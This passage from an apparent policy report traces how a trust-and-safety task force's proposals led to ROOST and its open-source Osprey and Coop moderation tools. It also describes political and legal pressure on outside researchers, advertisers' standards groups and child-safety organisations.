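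By 2023 Discord wanted to release its rules engine as open-source software, but hoped someone else would maintain it for other users. Proteus reported this in Annex 2 and used it to argue for a central organisation to look after such tools. Recommendation 5.1, the Tooling Accelerator, is largely the same idea.

In February 2024 Columbia University announced a Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium, led by François. The Institute of Global Politics (2024), which housed the consortium, said the project's "initial vision" came from the task force's report. The consortium planned a nonprofit to distribute open tools suited to smaller companies. The nonprofit launched as ROOST in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. Its press release, carried by The Manila Times (2025), announced more than $27 million in funding for the first four years.

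François became ROOST's president and Sugarman the vice-chair of its board. Stanford Law School's *Stronger Together* shows that they had already run a workshop on open safety software with Dave Willner and Juliet Shen, who became ROOST's head of product. In *Launching ROOST*, François also thanked Roth, Willner and Duffy for their guidance. Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox were the founding industry partners, and all but Google had had an employee on the task force.

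The link to the report is well documented, but François and Sugarman, who carried out one of the task force's main proposals, had helped to set its direction. Discord's wish to release its software also predated the report. The task force probably contributed most by bringing these people together and giving funders a written plan. Hewlett, which had paid for Annex 2, also contributed to the fund behind the consortium, and Eric Schmidt supported ROOST.

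ROOST did release the rules engine, under the name Osprey. It announced the software in July 2025 and brought out a first version in October. The stable version followed in early 2026. Miller and Ayu, in *Osprey*, explain how it works, and the photographers' forum could use it like this:

1. The forum sends Osprey a message each time something happens, such as a user uploading a picture.
2. Osprey checks the message against the forum's rules. One might cover accounts less than a day old whose pictures match the StopNCII.org list.
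3. If the rule applies, Osprey tells the forum to reject the picture and attaches a label to the account.
4. A moderator can then search past events for other accounts that used the same internet address.

Discord itself runs the open version, which checked about 400 million actions a day with 2,288 rules in December 2025. Five engineers had worked for months to separate the software from the company's internal systems. They did not release Discord's full set of rules, so each platform has to write its own. This fits Proteus's prediction that general machinery would be easier to share than tools for judging particular content.

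It is less certain that Osprey helps the small companies the recommendation was written for. The software is free, but someone has to install it and keep it running, and the search function needs a separate database. The first users named in ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* were Bluesky, Matrix and Discord, which all have safety staff. Coop, ROOST's tool for human reviewers, may suit small teams better. The Institute of Global Politics reported that ROOST built Coop from technology it bought from a start-up called Cove and opened to everyone. Twitter, by contrast, had closed off Smyte's technology after buying the company. By November 2026 ROOST had released Coop 1.0, and its *Coop for Kyodo* presented Kyodo, which has a small team, as an example of the tool's use.

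The published figures mostly measure how widely the tools are used. ROOST counted over 50 million events a day in Osprey at services such as Bluesky, and Discord wrote that more than 360 million people use platforms that run open safety tools. Neither figure shows how much abuse the tools stopped or how many innocent users they blocked. When ROOST launched, Platformer pointed out that Meta, Reddit and Snap had not joined.

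On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurately different tools detect child sexual abuse material. Three years earlier, Proteus had complained that buyers could hardly compare such tools.

### Pressure on researchers and funders

ROOST has grown while much of its field has shrunk. Platformer described large layoffs of safety staff from 2023 onwards and Meta's later decision to stop using automated systems that looked for harassment and misinformation. ROOST's design keeps it out of some of the political argument, because it supplies tools while each platform makes its own rules. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025) also noted this division.

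Outside researchers don't have that protection, because their work is to identify what is false or harmful. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse and disinformation, was investigated by a congressional committee and sued over its election research. Its director, Alex Stamos, stepped down in 2023, and its research manager, Renée DiResta, left in 2024. Both had been contributing experts to the task force.

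Advertisers also retreated. The staff had praised the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, through which advertisers agreed on common standards for keeping their adverts away from harmful content. In August 2024 X sued the alliance, and its parent organisation closed it within days. Recommendation 1.2 was meant to make safety matter to a platform's income, and the alliance was one of the few groups that could have done so.

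The staff had foreseen some of this. They warned that harassment of researchers was partly meant to discourage philanthropic investment, and recommendation 4.3 was to protect people who come under attack. But they described hostile governments mainly as part of the worldwide rise of autocracy, and counted on government aid as one source of help. In 2025 the United States closed its foreign aid agency, USAID. That December it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four people who ran groups opposing online hate or disinformation. The plan to bring more campaigners from abroad to Washington or San Francisco now looks much riskier than in 2023.

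Even work against child abuse has faced political pressure. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children keeps one of the main lists of hashes that platforms use to find abuse images. In early 2025 it removed mentions of transgender children from its website, reportedly because the government had threatened its funding.

In February 2025 a German court ordered X to let researchers use its data to track misinformation before that month's national election.
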